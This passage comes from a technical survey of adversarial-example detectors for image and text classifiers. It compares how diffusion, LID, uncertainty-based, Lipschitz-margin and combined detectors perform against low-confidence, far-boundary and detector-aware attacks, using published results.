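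The diffusion detector also learned from adversarial examples. Part of its kernel is a neural network trained on FGSM examples of size 1/255, with 10,000 for each of two versions of the attack. This training matters a lot for the smallest changes on ImageNet, where the size of the average gradient alone gave AUCs below 70%. But the kernel alone doesn't explain the results, since it reached only about 71% when given raw images instead of density gradients.

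The AUCs of 100% also need some caution because each test used only 500 clean images. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on them, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms per million clean images.

Because the diffusion model doesn't depend on the classifier, the detector also works on attacks made for a different classifier. When the detectors were set up for a ResNet-50 but the adversarial examples came from a ResNet-101, the AUC of Mahalanobis distance on the basic iterative attack fell from 98.4% to 76.8%, while that of the diffusion detector stayed at 100%. The drawback is that the diffusion detector flags tampering even when it causes no error. If some of the images no longer fooled the ResNet-50, the detector would have flagged those harmless images too.

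Detection may not depend on a precise model of the training data. Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to detect attacks on CIFAR-10 images and still got AUCs between 96.6% and 99.9% at 2/255. Perhaps the density gradient mostly reflects the difference between natural images in general and images with artificial fine detail. If so, harmless noise might cause false alarms, as it could with PixelDefend. The experiments can't settle this, because Zhang and colleagues compared attacked images only with unaltered ones.

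The clearest disadvantage is computing time. Checking a CIFAR-10 image takes 0.043 seconds on one graphics card, not much more than with the other methods. But for a million ImageNet images, the same card would need about 27 days, compared with 19 hours for Mahalanobis distance. Reducing the images to 128 by 128 pixels cuts the time by two-thirds, and the AUC was still 99.9% on the one attack tested.

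Two detectors from 2026 do not need a model of clean images. According to *USAD*, detection with diffusion models is vulnerable to attackers who also use diffusion models. *USAD* still probes images with random noise, but it measures how the classifier's activations respond, so it needs no generative model. However, its test judges batches instead of single images. In the experiments, batches of ten attacked images were enough for almost certain detection at 4/255.

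Boughdiri and colleagues train a GAN's discriminator, the part that tells real images from generated ones, to recognise clean images and five types of attack. Their full system also measures how predictions change when the image is transformed, and has an AUC of 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet. Because it learns from labelled attacks, it lacks the main advantage of a generative model, which is that modelling clean images might also make it possible to detect new kinds of attack.

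## Tests on adversarial examples far from the boundary

Researchers can better isolate how the confidence of the errors affects a detector by keeping the attack the same and raising only kappa, the logit gap that the attack must reach. Comparing PGD with DeepFool can't isolate this effect, because the two attacks also differ in many other ways. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, raised kappa in this way to test LID, the activation detector that uses the spread of an input's distances to its neighbours.

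### LID at rising attack confidence

They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of two datasets, using five values of kappa. For each value, they trained a new detector on examples from the same attack with the same kappa, which is more help than a real defender would get. The table gives the results for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Kappa | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: flagged | Digits: AUC | Digits: flagged |
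|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 86.0% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 78.6% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43.3% | 77.8% | 31.5% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 81.9% | 48.9% |

Lu and colleagues give no false positive rate for the flagged shares, so the AUCs are the safer comparison. Both columns fall together, however, and on CIFAR-10 nearly all of the drop has occurred by the time kappa reaches 20.

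In earlier experiments, detectors might have failed on confident errors only because they were calibrated on a different kind of attack. That can't be the whole explanation here, because each detector was trained on examples with the same confidence as those it was tested on. The distances must have become more like those of clean images. We would expect this if a higher kappa moves the activations in among those of the wrong class. Detection partly recovered on digits at a kappa of 40, perhaps because the attack had started to push the activations past those of the wrong class, but the experiment doesn't test this.

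A defender who doesn't know which kappa to expect could train on all five values at once. Lu and colleagues tried this and were surprised that the detector got worse. On CIFAR-10, the share of examples it flagged fell from 89.2% to 44.6% at a kappa of 0, but only from 43.2% to 42.7% at a kappa of 20. One possible reason is that the logistic regression behind LID learns a single weight for each layer, so it can't weight the layers differently for low-confidence and high-confidence examples.

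The decline isn't perfectly regular, and the kind of perturbation can matter as much as the confidence. Lu and colleagues also tested the elastic-net attack (EAD), which is related to Carlini-Wagner but penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as their L2 size. In one version of this attack, LID's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 82.2% at a confidence setting (kappa) of 0, rose to 92.3% at 10 and fell back to 82.9% at 30.

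Without retraining, LID does far worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested one LID detector trained on Carlini-Wagner examples and another trained on FGSM examples. The attacker, unaware of both detectors, made high-confidence adversarial examples by changing each pixel value by at most 0.015, or about 4/255. These cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. LID flagged only 3% of them as adversarial, close to the 2% of real test images it flagged.

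The paper also raises the question of whether a high LID is a property of adversarial examples in general or a by-product of certain attacks. The results from Lu and colleagues' retrained detectors suggest an answer in between. Their AUC of 83% means that high-confidence adversarial examples still differ from clean images in their distances, but too little for the detectors to be of much use where attacks are rare.

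### Confidence and transfer

Attackers also raise kappa to make their examples transfer to other networks. Lu and colleagues simulated this by making examples on one network and testing them on a second network protected by LID. The detector's training examples again came from the same attack with the same kappa, but were made for the network it protected.

The detection rates alone are misleading because many of the transferred images failed to fool the second network, and an undetected image does no harm if the network labels it correctly. The next table therefore gives the share of all attacked images that were both undetected and mislabelled, calculated from the rates in the paper. The EAD columns use the elastic-net version of the attack.

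| Kappa | Digits: Carlini-Wagner | Digits: EAD | CIFAR-10: Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10: EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 28.5% | 48.4% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| 40 | 61.4% | 68.0% | 9.6% | 19.4% |

On digits, LID's detection rate for Carlini-Wagner examples rose from 26% at a kappa of 0 to 36% at a kappa of 40. The harm still grew, because many more examples fooled the second network and LID caught too few of them to offset the increase.

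MagNet, an autoencoder defence, may cope better. Lu and colleagues describe it as robust to the Carlini-Wagner attack at different confidence levels when the attacker is unaware of it. This fits the argument for generative detectors, some of which score inputs without using the classifier.

### Far-boundary attacks on text

The widest comparison of detectors on confident errors concerns text. Yin and colleagues altered standard attacks so that they keep searching after the label changes. A far-boundary adversarial example x′, made from a text x, has to satisfy

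f(x′) ≠ f(x) and p(f(x′) | x′) ≥ t,

where t is the probability threshold, 0.9 on most of their datasets. It must also pass the attack's usual checks that the grammar and meaning have survived.

An attack needs little extra work to make the classifier confident in the wrong label. In one text about American football, changing "rock" to "trembles" made the classifier give the wrong label a probability of 57%. Also changing "still" to "again" raised that to 95%. On SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, an attack called TextFooler needed an average of 108 queries to the classifier to produce far-boundary examples, compared with 95 for ordinary ones. Its success rate fell only from 95.1% to 94.8%. Human raters scored how well the altered SST-2 texts kept their meaning. Averaged over three attacks, the scores were 3.96 out of 5 for ordinary examples and 3.90 for far-boundary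 ones.

### How ADDMU works

Yin and colleagues based their detector, ADDMU, on the idea that a classifier's prediction for a text can have a high probability and still be uncertain in other ways. ADDMU computes two scores.

Model uncertainty is the variance of the probabilities over ten runs with dropout, the same kind of variance score that ensemble detectors use. Data uncertainty comes from the text instead. The detector makes N copies, hides randomly chosen words in each, and averages how much probability the original label y fails to get:

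DU(x) = (1/N) · Σ (1 − p_y(xᵢ)), summed over the copies xᵢ.

For most datasets N is 100, with 25 copies at each of four hiding rates from 10% to 40%. Hiding "trembles" removes part of the attack, so the probability of the wrong label should fall in copies without that word.

The scores have different scales, so the detector turns each into a p-value, the share of clean texts with a score at least as high. Fisher's method then combines the p-values. If q_m and q_d are the p-values for model and data uncertainty, and the two are independent on clean texts, then

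−2 · (ln q_m + ln q_d)

follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. In this case the combined p-value has a simple form. With q = q_m · q_d, it is

q · (1 − ln q).

Two mildly unusual scores can count as much as a single very unusual one. A text with p-values of 10% on both scores gets a combined p-value of 5.6%, and so does a text with 50% on one and 2% on the other.

The two scores are probably not independent, since a vague sentence could easily rate high on both. This affects only the accuracy of the 5.6% figure. The ranking of the texts stays the same, and Yin and colleagues choose the threshold from the false positive rate they are willing to accept.

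### Which families lose accuracy

The next table shows the share of TextFooler examples that each method caught on SST-2 at a false positive rate of 10%. The classifier was BERT.

| Method | Family | Regular | Far-boundary | AUC, regular → far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | None | 64.0% | 31.2% | 88.0% → 81.9% |
| Density of activations (RDE) | Metric | 62.9% | 31.9% | 86.5% → 81.5% |
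| Distance to neighbours (DIST) | Metric | 64.0% | 20.7% | 87.9% → 81.6% |
| Perplexity | Generative | 31.2% | 41.9% | 72.4% → 80.6% |
| Replacing rare words (FGWS) | Inconsistency | 62.9% | 61.8% | 76.5% → 77.9% |
| Data uncertainty alone | Inconsistency | 60.6% | 55.4% | 87.8% → 84.5% |
| Model uncertainty alone | Ensemble | 51.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% → 85.4% |
| ADDMU | Ensemble and inconsistency | 67.1% | 62.0% | 88.8% → 88.0% |

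An appendix to the paper gives ADDMU's far-boundary rate as 59.4% instead of 62.0%, which would put it slightly behind FGWS. The samples also differ in size, with 1,290 regular examples and 295 far-boundary ones.

Both metric methods lose about as much as the plain softmax probability, or more. Yin and colleagues suspect that such methods only approximate the softmax, and the formula for DIST supports this. DIST is the distance to the predicted class minus the distance to the nearest other class, so it is close to zero for an input midway between two classes, however far the input is from both. The subtraction removes the overall distance from the classes, which is the information the Mahalanobis distance has beyond a logit gap.

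RDE measures how densely a class's training data surround the input, after discarding outliers. Its detection rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack that Yin and colleagues tried with BERT. Because RDE doesn't subtract anything, this drop is more damaging to the metric family than a drop in a detector that does.

Perplexity detection, by contrast, improved in 12 of the 16 cases. Perplexity measures how badly a separate language model predicts the text, so the classifier's confidence doesn't affect it. Reaching 90% probability may take more substitutions than flipping the label, and each can make the wording a bit stranger. But detection rates were low to begin with, and even at 41.9% the detector missed most of the attacks.

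FGWS replaces infrequent words with more common ones and measures the drop in probability. Its detection rate stayed about the same against TextFooler, but on SST-2 it fell from 37.6% to 20.4% against BAE, another attack that substitutes words. FGWS isn't designed for attacks that misspell words.

### Does dropout survive higher confidence?

On text, detection by model uncertainty went up slightly, which seems odd given the experiments on images. When Feinman and colleagues let an image attack continue past the label change, dropout uncertainty hardly ever rose.

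This is partly because the score for BERT doesn't come from dropout alone. Yin and colleagues found that it helped to average the score over ten copies of the text with some words hidden, a technique from the inconsistency family. They left this step out for RoBERTa, a related language model, where the detection rate fell from 78.0% to 55.9%. ADDMU as a whole fell slightly further, from 78.4% to 54.6%.

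Most of the difference probably comes from what "far" means. On SST-2, the threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of only about 2.2. If dropout typically shifts the gap by 1 in either direction, the probability moves between about 0.77 and 0.96, which produces plenty of variance. At a gap of 20, the same shifts would leave the probability above 0.99999999, and the variance would almost vanish. ADDMU has not been tested at gaps close to those in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

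### Is it worse than guessing?

Yin and colleagues write that existing detectors do "worse than random guess" on far-boundary examples. They judge this by F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and they take 50% as the value for guessing. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts,

F1 = 2 · TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR).

RDE did much better than random guessing in the SST-2 test, where the false positive rate was fixed at 10%. At that rate, a detector that guesses at random also flags 10% of the attacks, which gives it an F1 of 16.7%. RDE flagged 31.9% of the attacks, for an F1 of 45.0%, and its AUC was 81.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A random detector can reach an F1 of 50% by flagging half of all texts, but its false positive rate is then 50%.

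Other attacks on SST-2 lowered RDE's AUC to about 72.5%, still well above chance. With BERT, the softmax probability came closest to random guessing, catching 10.2% of far-boundary examples at the 10% false positive rate on pairs of sentences with deliberate misspellings. RDE scored below a random guesser in one test, which used regular examples rather than far-boundary ones and a small recurrent network in place of BERT. Its F1 against TextFooler in that test was 15.6%.

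The detectors lost much, but not all, of their accuracy. On SST-2, RDE's AUC fell by only five points while its detection rate halved, so AUC can be a poor guide to performance at a particular threshold.

Yin and colleagues say ADDMU keeps more than 90% of its performance on far-boundary examples, which is true of its AUC with BERT but not of its detection rates. On SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, its detection rate for TextFooler attacks dropped from 68.9% to 53.6% on far-boundary examples. Model uncertainty alone detected more of these examples, at 60.2%. Yin and colleagues also tuned ADDMU's settings on 100 attacked texts per dataset, but ran RDE and FGWS with their published settings.

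Some of the missed attacks weren't adversarial examples. In one review, BAE changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which made the new label correct. When people relabelled the SST-2 texts altered by BAE, they found that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the texts ADDMU missed and 13.6% of those it caught. An attack can produce a confident prediction by changing what the text means, and accepting such a text shouldn't count as a detector error.

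### Confidence far from the training data

A network can also assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in its training data. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some point, the path αx stays inside a single region, where every logit changes at a constant rate:

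zᵢ(αx) = aᵢ · α + bᵢ.

If class 1 has the steepest slope and class 2 the next steepest, the gap between them is

(a₁ − a₂) · α + (b₁ − b₂),

which grows without limit unless the slopes are equal. With a slope difference of 0.2 and a constant of −1, the gap is 1 at α = 10 and 19 at α = 100. The probability in a two-class problem goes from 0.73 to 0.99999999, although the input has only become less like the training data.

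Pixel values can't exceed 1, so a photograph can't be scaled up like this, and the proof doesn't by itself establish anything about images within the normal range. But it does show that we can't generally expect a ReLU network to have low confidence far from its training data. Tests for a small logit gap fail completely on such inputs. Kernel density and the Mahalanobis distance should detect them if their activations also move away from those of the training data. A cosine comparison could miss them, because far along the path the activations keep growing in length while their direction settles.

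As a remedy, Hein and colleagues train the network to be uncertain about noise images and about the nearby points it classifies most confidently. This helps only in the regions covered by the training, and the same argument about slopes still applies infinitely far out.

### Training for low confidence

In 2020, Stutz, Hein and Schiele applied a similar idea to adversarial examples. Their confidence-calibrated adversarial training lowers the classifier's confidence as the change to the input grows, so that a threshold on the highest class probability can reject the attack.

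The probabilities the network should learn are a mixture,

λ · (all probability on the true class) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class),

with

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ.

An unaltered image has λ = 1, so the target is full certainty. Once the change δ reaches the limit ε, the target is complete uncertainty. The exponent ρ controls how quickly certainty decreases as δ grows. With ρ = 10 and ten classes, a change of half the limit already lowers the target for the true class to about 10.1%. During training, the attack searches for the wrong label the network would give most confidently.

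This addresses the cause of the problem, because training lowers the high probability that makes a confident error look normal. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the low confidence would carry over to larger changes and other norms, but the training does not guarantee this. An informed attacker will look for the confident errors that training missed. The method also requires retraining the classifier, so it loses one of the usual advantages of a detector.

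### A test with two sides

Most tests that use the decision boundary treat closeness to it as suspicious. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, also do the reverse. They start from two facts about natural images. A search guided by gradients quickly finds a nearby change that alters the label, yet random noise almost never does. Their detector checks for both:

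- It adds random noise and measures how much the probabilities change. A large change is suspicious.
- It attacks the image and counts the steps needed to change the label, once towards a randomly chosen class and once towards any other class. A large number of steps is suspicious.

An adversarial example that barely crosses the boundary should fail the noise test. One pushed far enough past the boundary to withstand noise should be too hard to move back across it.

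In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an attack that also minimised the effect of noise produced images as stable as natural ones after about 100 attack steps. At almost the same point, these images began to need more steps than natural images to reach a random class. After 400 attack steps, the middle ranges of the two groups' step counts hardly overlapped.

In this experiment, "far" has yet another meaning, which is that moving the altered image out of its class takes more effort, not that its softmax probability is higher. The attack aims for the clean image's probabilities with those of the true class and the target class swapped, so the model should be about as confident about the altered image as about the original. Yu and colleagues avoided extreme probabilities because they found that these made the prediction change more under noise.

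The table gives detection rates on ImageNet against an attacker who is unaware of the detector, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Largest change per value | Attack | Two-sided test | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | PGD | 97.6% | 66.9% |
| 0.03 | Carlini-Wagner | 98.1% | 30.4% |
| 0.1 | PGD | 89.6% | 57.2% |
| 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner | 57.0% | 1.4% |

Against an attacker who optimises for all parts of the test at once, the worst detection rate on ImageNet was 49% at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% at 10%. Yu and colleagues used their own attack, so a better one could lower these detection rates. A false positive rate of 10% also means about 100,000 false alarms in a million mostly clean images.

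Counting the steps needed to reach any other class detected almost none of these informed attacks. This may be because the original image, which has a different label, is always fairly close to the adversarial example. Reaching a randomly chosen class can take more steps.

Yu and colleagues recommend the test only where both facts about natural images hold, and they say CIFAR-10 violates both. On CIFAR-10, their network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 on ImageNet, and the images are relatively farther from the boundary. Many clean CIFAR-10 images also have probabilities so close to 1 that the search takes too many steps to change the label. The test is also slow, taking about 5 seconds to check one clean ImageNet photograph, or about 58 days for a million.

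### A guarantee and where it ends

The Lipschitz-margin detectors that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 reject images that are too close to the boundary. This can catch confident errors because a small change to an image can produce only a limited logit gap. The defender sets a maximum L2 perturbation size ε in advance, and a certified detector must reject every successful attack up to that size, whatever method produced it.

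If a valid Lipschitz constant L is known, the rule is to reject any input with a gap below

√2 · L · ε.

With L at 1 and ε at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. To get a gap of 5, an attacker would have to change the image by at least 3.5, which is seven times ε. Raising kappa does not help an attacker who has to stay within ε.

The guarantee holds only up to ε, and raising ε increases false alarms. The table shows the false positive rates on CIFAR-10 for a network built to have a Lipschitz constant L of 1 and for a standard network. For the standard network, the detector estimates L from each input and its surroundings. The last column gives the share of successful attacks for which this estimate was high enough for the proof to hold.

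| Declared size (L2) | False positives, constant of 1 | False positives, standard network | Attacks covered by the proof, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | — | — |

On the standard network, the detector rejected every attack in this test, including those the proof doesn't cover. But checking whether the proof covers an input requires the original clean image, which a defender doesn't have. The last column can therefore be measured in an experiment, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input.

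Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who used the full declared perturbation size to maximize the wrong label's lead. No such example evaded either of their practical detectors on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% fooled the classifier and evaded the simpler detector, and at most 0.9% did so against the more elaborate one. These results are direct evidence on confident errors, and they are better than any LID or RDE achieved.

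The declared sizes are very small, however. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual limit in tests, gives an L2 size of 1.74, more than 17 times the declared size at which the standard network produced 29.5% false positives. On ImageNet, a vision transformer had a lower false positive rate, 26.6%, at a larger declared size of 1.0, but this is still small for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 colour values, an L2 size of 1.0 changes each by about two-thirds of a single brightness step. Yu and colleagues' largest attacks, at 0.1 per value, could reach an L2 size of almost 39 on such an image.

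## Combined detectors and attackers who know the detector

Detectors from different families often miss different attacks. For instance, kernel density often catches attacks that continue far past the label change, which dropout usually misses. Combining detectors might therefore catch attacks that one of them would miss alone, and ADDMU tries to do this for text.

### Voting and trained combiners

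The simplest combined detector rejects an input if any of its members would. This rule never catches fewer attacks than its best member, but it also combines the members' false alarms. If two independent tests each flag 5% of clean inputs, 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of clean inputs pass both, so together the tests flag 9.75%. Five such tests would flag 22.6%. Real tests are rarely independent, since a blurry photograph may trigger several at once, but two tests that each flag 5% of clean inputs always flag between 5% and 10% together.

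Suppose a detector rejects an input when either of two independent tests flags it. To keep the total at 5% of clean inputs, each test needs a stricter threshold that flags only 2.5% of them. If the detector instead rejects an input only when both tests flag it, each test can flag 22.4% of clean inputs, because both will flag the same one only 5% of the time.

A trained combiner uses the scores themselves instead of votes. Logistic regression, the usual choice, learns a weight w for each score s and a constant b:

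p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ))).

The system rejects the input if p is above a single threshold, so there is only one false positive rate to set.

To compare these rules, suppose two independent scores are normally distributed on clean inputs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One attack raises both scores by 1.5. A second attack raises the first score by 3 and leaves the other unchanged. The table shows the detection rates when every rule has a false positive rate of 5%.

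| Rule | Both scores rise by 1.5 | Only the first score rises, by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 44% | 91% |
| Second test alone | 44% | 5% |
| Reject if either test does | 54% | 86% |
| Reject if both tests do | 59% | 22% |
| Sum of the scores, equal weights | 68% | 68% |

Adding the scores works best when an attack raises both slightly. If each test misses attacks that the other catches, it is better to reject an input that either test flags. A combiner trained only on the second attack would put all its weight on the first score, and would catch 5% of the inputs from an attack that raised only the other score.

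Voting also needs detectors with few false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested a cascade that applied a separate test to each of several layers and rejected an image if it failed any of them. Its designers had reported that the first test caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. On Carlini-Wagner examples, that test caught 62% with a 37% false positive rate on handwritten digits, and 56% with a 40% false positive rate on CIFAR-10. The full cascade flagged 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

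### ENAD and Argos

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, present a trained combiner called ENAD. It computes three scores at each of four layers (LID, the Mahalanobis distance and the score of a one-class support vector machine) and combines all twelve by logistic regression. They first checked how much the detectors overlapped and found that, for any two detectors, many adversarial examples were caught by only one.

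ENAD had the best AUC, or tied for it, in 22 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. The gains were largest on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, for example, its AUC on DeepFool was 89.4%, compared with 85.2% for the best single detector.

In those tests, Craighero and colleagues trained the logistic regression on the same attack they tested it against. When they trained it only on FGSM, ENAD was best in 7 of 18 combinations, and the one-class support vector machine used by itself was best in 9. Each cell below gives the AUC after training on the attack being tested, then after training on FGSM.

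| Network, dataset and attack | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class SVM | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, basic iterative | 98.1% → 31.5% | 99.1% → 98.1% | 99.3% → 95.8% | 99.5% → 60.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, basic iterative | 96.8% → 46.1% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 95.8% → 94.2% | 99.3% → 96.7% |
| ResNet, house numbers, Carlini-Wagner | 88.2% → 76.4% | 92.1% → 86.9% | 93.3% → 89.7% | 94.6% → 81.7% |

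In the first row, one unreliable member probably worsened the combination's performance. In the second row, LID also did worse than chance, but ENAD still beat all three members. A defender who has seen only FGSM cannot know in advance which outcome to expect.

All three members of ENAD are metric methods that read the same activations, so an attack that moves those activations close to the wrong class's could defeat all of them. Argos, the detector in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image*, uses more varied evidence. It uses a PixelCNN to redraw three horizontal bands of the image, each from the rows above it and the classifier's label. If the label is right, the redrawn bands should resemble the originals. But if the classifier labels an altered 7 as a 1, the PixelCNN has to continue the top of a 7 as if it were a 1, and the result should match the input poorly. Argos therefore tests whether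 the label conflicts with the visible content, which is needed to catch a confident error with ordinary activations.

Argos measures how much the redrawn images differ from the original in the classifier's activations and in its probabilities. It adds two scores from earlier detectors: PixelDefend's pixel likelihood and the density of the activations for the predicted class. A random forest (a large set of decision trees), trained on DeepFool and PGD examples, combines the four measures. A second model learns only what is normal for clean images, so that the detector isn't limited to the attacks used in training.

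The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10. The last column is for an informed attacker.

| Measure | DeepFool | PGD, 4/255 | Carlini-Wagner | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in activations after redrawing | 54% | 77% | 67% | 93% |
| Change in probabilities after redrawing | 84% | 64% | 73% | 53% |
| Pixel likelihood | 59% | 98% | 99% | 70% |
| Density of activations | 90% | 73% | 95% | 31% |
| Likelihood and density together | 84% | 97% | 90% | 40% |
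| All four | 92% | 97% | 99% | 91% |

Pixel likelihood and activation density have different weaknesses. Combining them avoids the worst failures of either against attackers who don't know about the detector, although the pair does worse than either one alone on Carlini-Wagner. All four measures together come within two percentage points of the best single measure in every column. This is good evidence that different families can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

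Across all attacks and three datasets, Argos caught an average of 80.7% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 67.4% for PixelDefend and 37.7% for the density detector. Against the informed attacker, it caught 71% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on a 16-class subset of ImageNet, while the other two detectors caught between 1% and 13%. This attacker tried to evade only the likelihood and the density. The researchers thought it couldn't evade the other two measures because it can't directly control the redrawn images. An attacker who finds a way to influence those measures too may therefore evade Argos more often.

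Argos is also weak when the true and false classes look alike, as when a long-haired cat is labelled as a dog. It takes about a second per image on one graphics card, so a million images take about 12 days.

### Comparisons under common conditions

The results for ENAD and Argos come from their own developers, who chose the attacks and the competing detectors. Independent comparisons reduce the risk that such choices favor the developers' own detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and released their testing framework so that others can test new detectors under the same conditions. They argue that earlier reviews classified detectors without comparing them experimentally, and that Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors without ranking them.

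Their attackers know the classifier completely, know only its training data, or can only observe its inputs and outputs. None of these attackers knows the detector, so a good result doesn't mean that a detector can withstand one who does.

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors built for out-of-distribution inputs also catch adversarial examples. They added attacks to a standard benchmark and ran 16 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. The attacks targeted only the classifier, which made the test easier for the detectors. They rated none of the detectors as fully robust and only two as partly robust: Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector and a later variant of it.

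The other 14 include detectors that use activations, logits or probabilities, and some of them get excellent results on ordinary out-of-distribution images. Their failure is understandable, because an adversarial example still shows the same kind of object as the training data. Lorenz and colleagues recommend running at least this basic test on every new out-of-distribution detector. They put resistance to attackers who know the detector at the end of their roadmap and don't consider it the ultimate goal for such detectors.

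### Ten detectors and three levels of attacker knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested each of ten detectors against both unaware and informed attackers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed against an unaware attacker who used a stronger attack than the original papers had tried. An informed attacker beat all ten. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets.

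The next table shows some of the results. The last column gives the average L2 size of a successful attack, first on the undefended classifier and then on the classifier with its detector.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, digits | Flags 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network, digits | Flags 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network attached to a hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Flags 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |
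| Kernel density, digits | Detects the attack | 2.05 → 3.81 |

Only the kernel density detector forced attackers to make much larger changes to the images, and people begin to notice changes at a size of 3.81. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. The detector attached to a hidden layer forced a 34% increase in the size of the changes, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

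The partly informed attacker did nearly as well. Against the detector with an extra class, 98% of attacks succeeded, with changes only 4% larger than those needed without the detector. Against the detector attached to a hidden layer, low-confidence examples succeeded 84% of the time. Raising their confidence increased this to 98% but required changes 28% larger. Examples far from the decision boundary therefore help even an attacker who knows what kind of detector is in place but can't inspect it.

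One detector looked for unusual values in an image's least important principal components, the directions in which the training data vary least. It worked on handwritten digits because images in the standard dataset have a border of pixels that are almost always exactly zero, and attacks usually change those pixels slightly. The signal therefore depended on the dataset rather than on a general property of attacks, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

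The dropout detector shows how easily a weak test can make a detector look fairly robust. It caught 95% of the unaware attacker's examples on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first informed attack that Carlini and Wagner tried, but a better attack then defeated it.

### Informed attackers in recent evaluations

Some newer detectors, such as Rojas's student-teacher method and *GraphRectify*, have kept part of their accuracy against informed attackers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, test a detector trained specifically for this situation. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to give the correct label to images that fool the classifier and were made to challenge the verifier too. If the classifier labels an image c, the detector score is

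1 − (the verifier's probability for class c).

An altered 7 that the classifier labels 1 gets a high score if the verifier still labels it 7. The detector amounts to an ensemble of two models, only one of which was adversarially trained.

They compared it with four simpler detectors and attacked each one using its own score. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples, with changes of up to 8/255, that each detector accepted at a false positive rate of about 5%. The energy score is calculated from all the logits. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

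| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Highest softmax probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

The attacks evaded the simpler detectors. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance to 0.55%, far below the 50% expected by chance, which means it almost always rated adversarial inputs as less suspicious than clean ones.

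The verifier is a clear improvement, but it still accepts more than half of the attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 21.5% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Its success comes almost entirely from training on attacks aimed at both networks. In a test of one network, removing that training raised the share of accepted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 99.8%.

Two attacks that the verifier hadn't seen in training gave almost the same results as PGD, but both had the same L-infinity limit. A Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3.0 got past it 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, 94.5% on house numbers and 37.6% on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a weakness across types of perturbation, but the size of the perturbation may also matter. On a 32 by 32 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of only 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes than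 the verifier trained on. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, where the same change per value has an L2 size of about 5.2, so 3.0 would be comparatively small on the one dataset where the verifier stopped most of the attacks.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to expect informed attackers to be hard to detect. It proves that a detector robust to changes of size e can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size e/2, though the classifier may be too slow to run.

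Here the classifier and its detector count as one system, which either gives an input a label or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it y.
- For every input within distance e of x, it either gives the label y or rejects the input.

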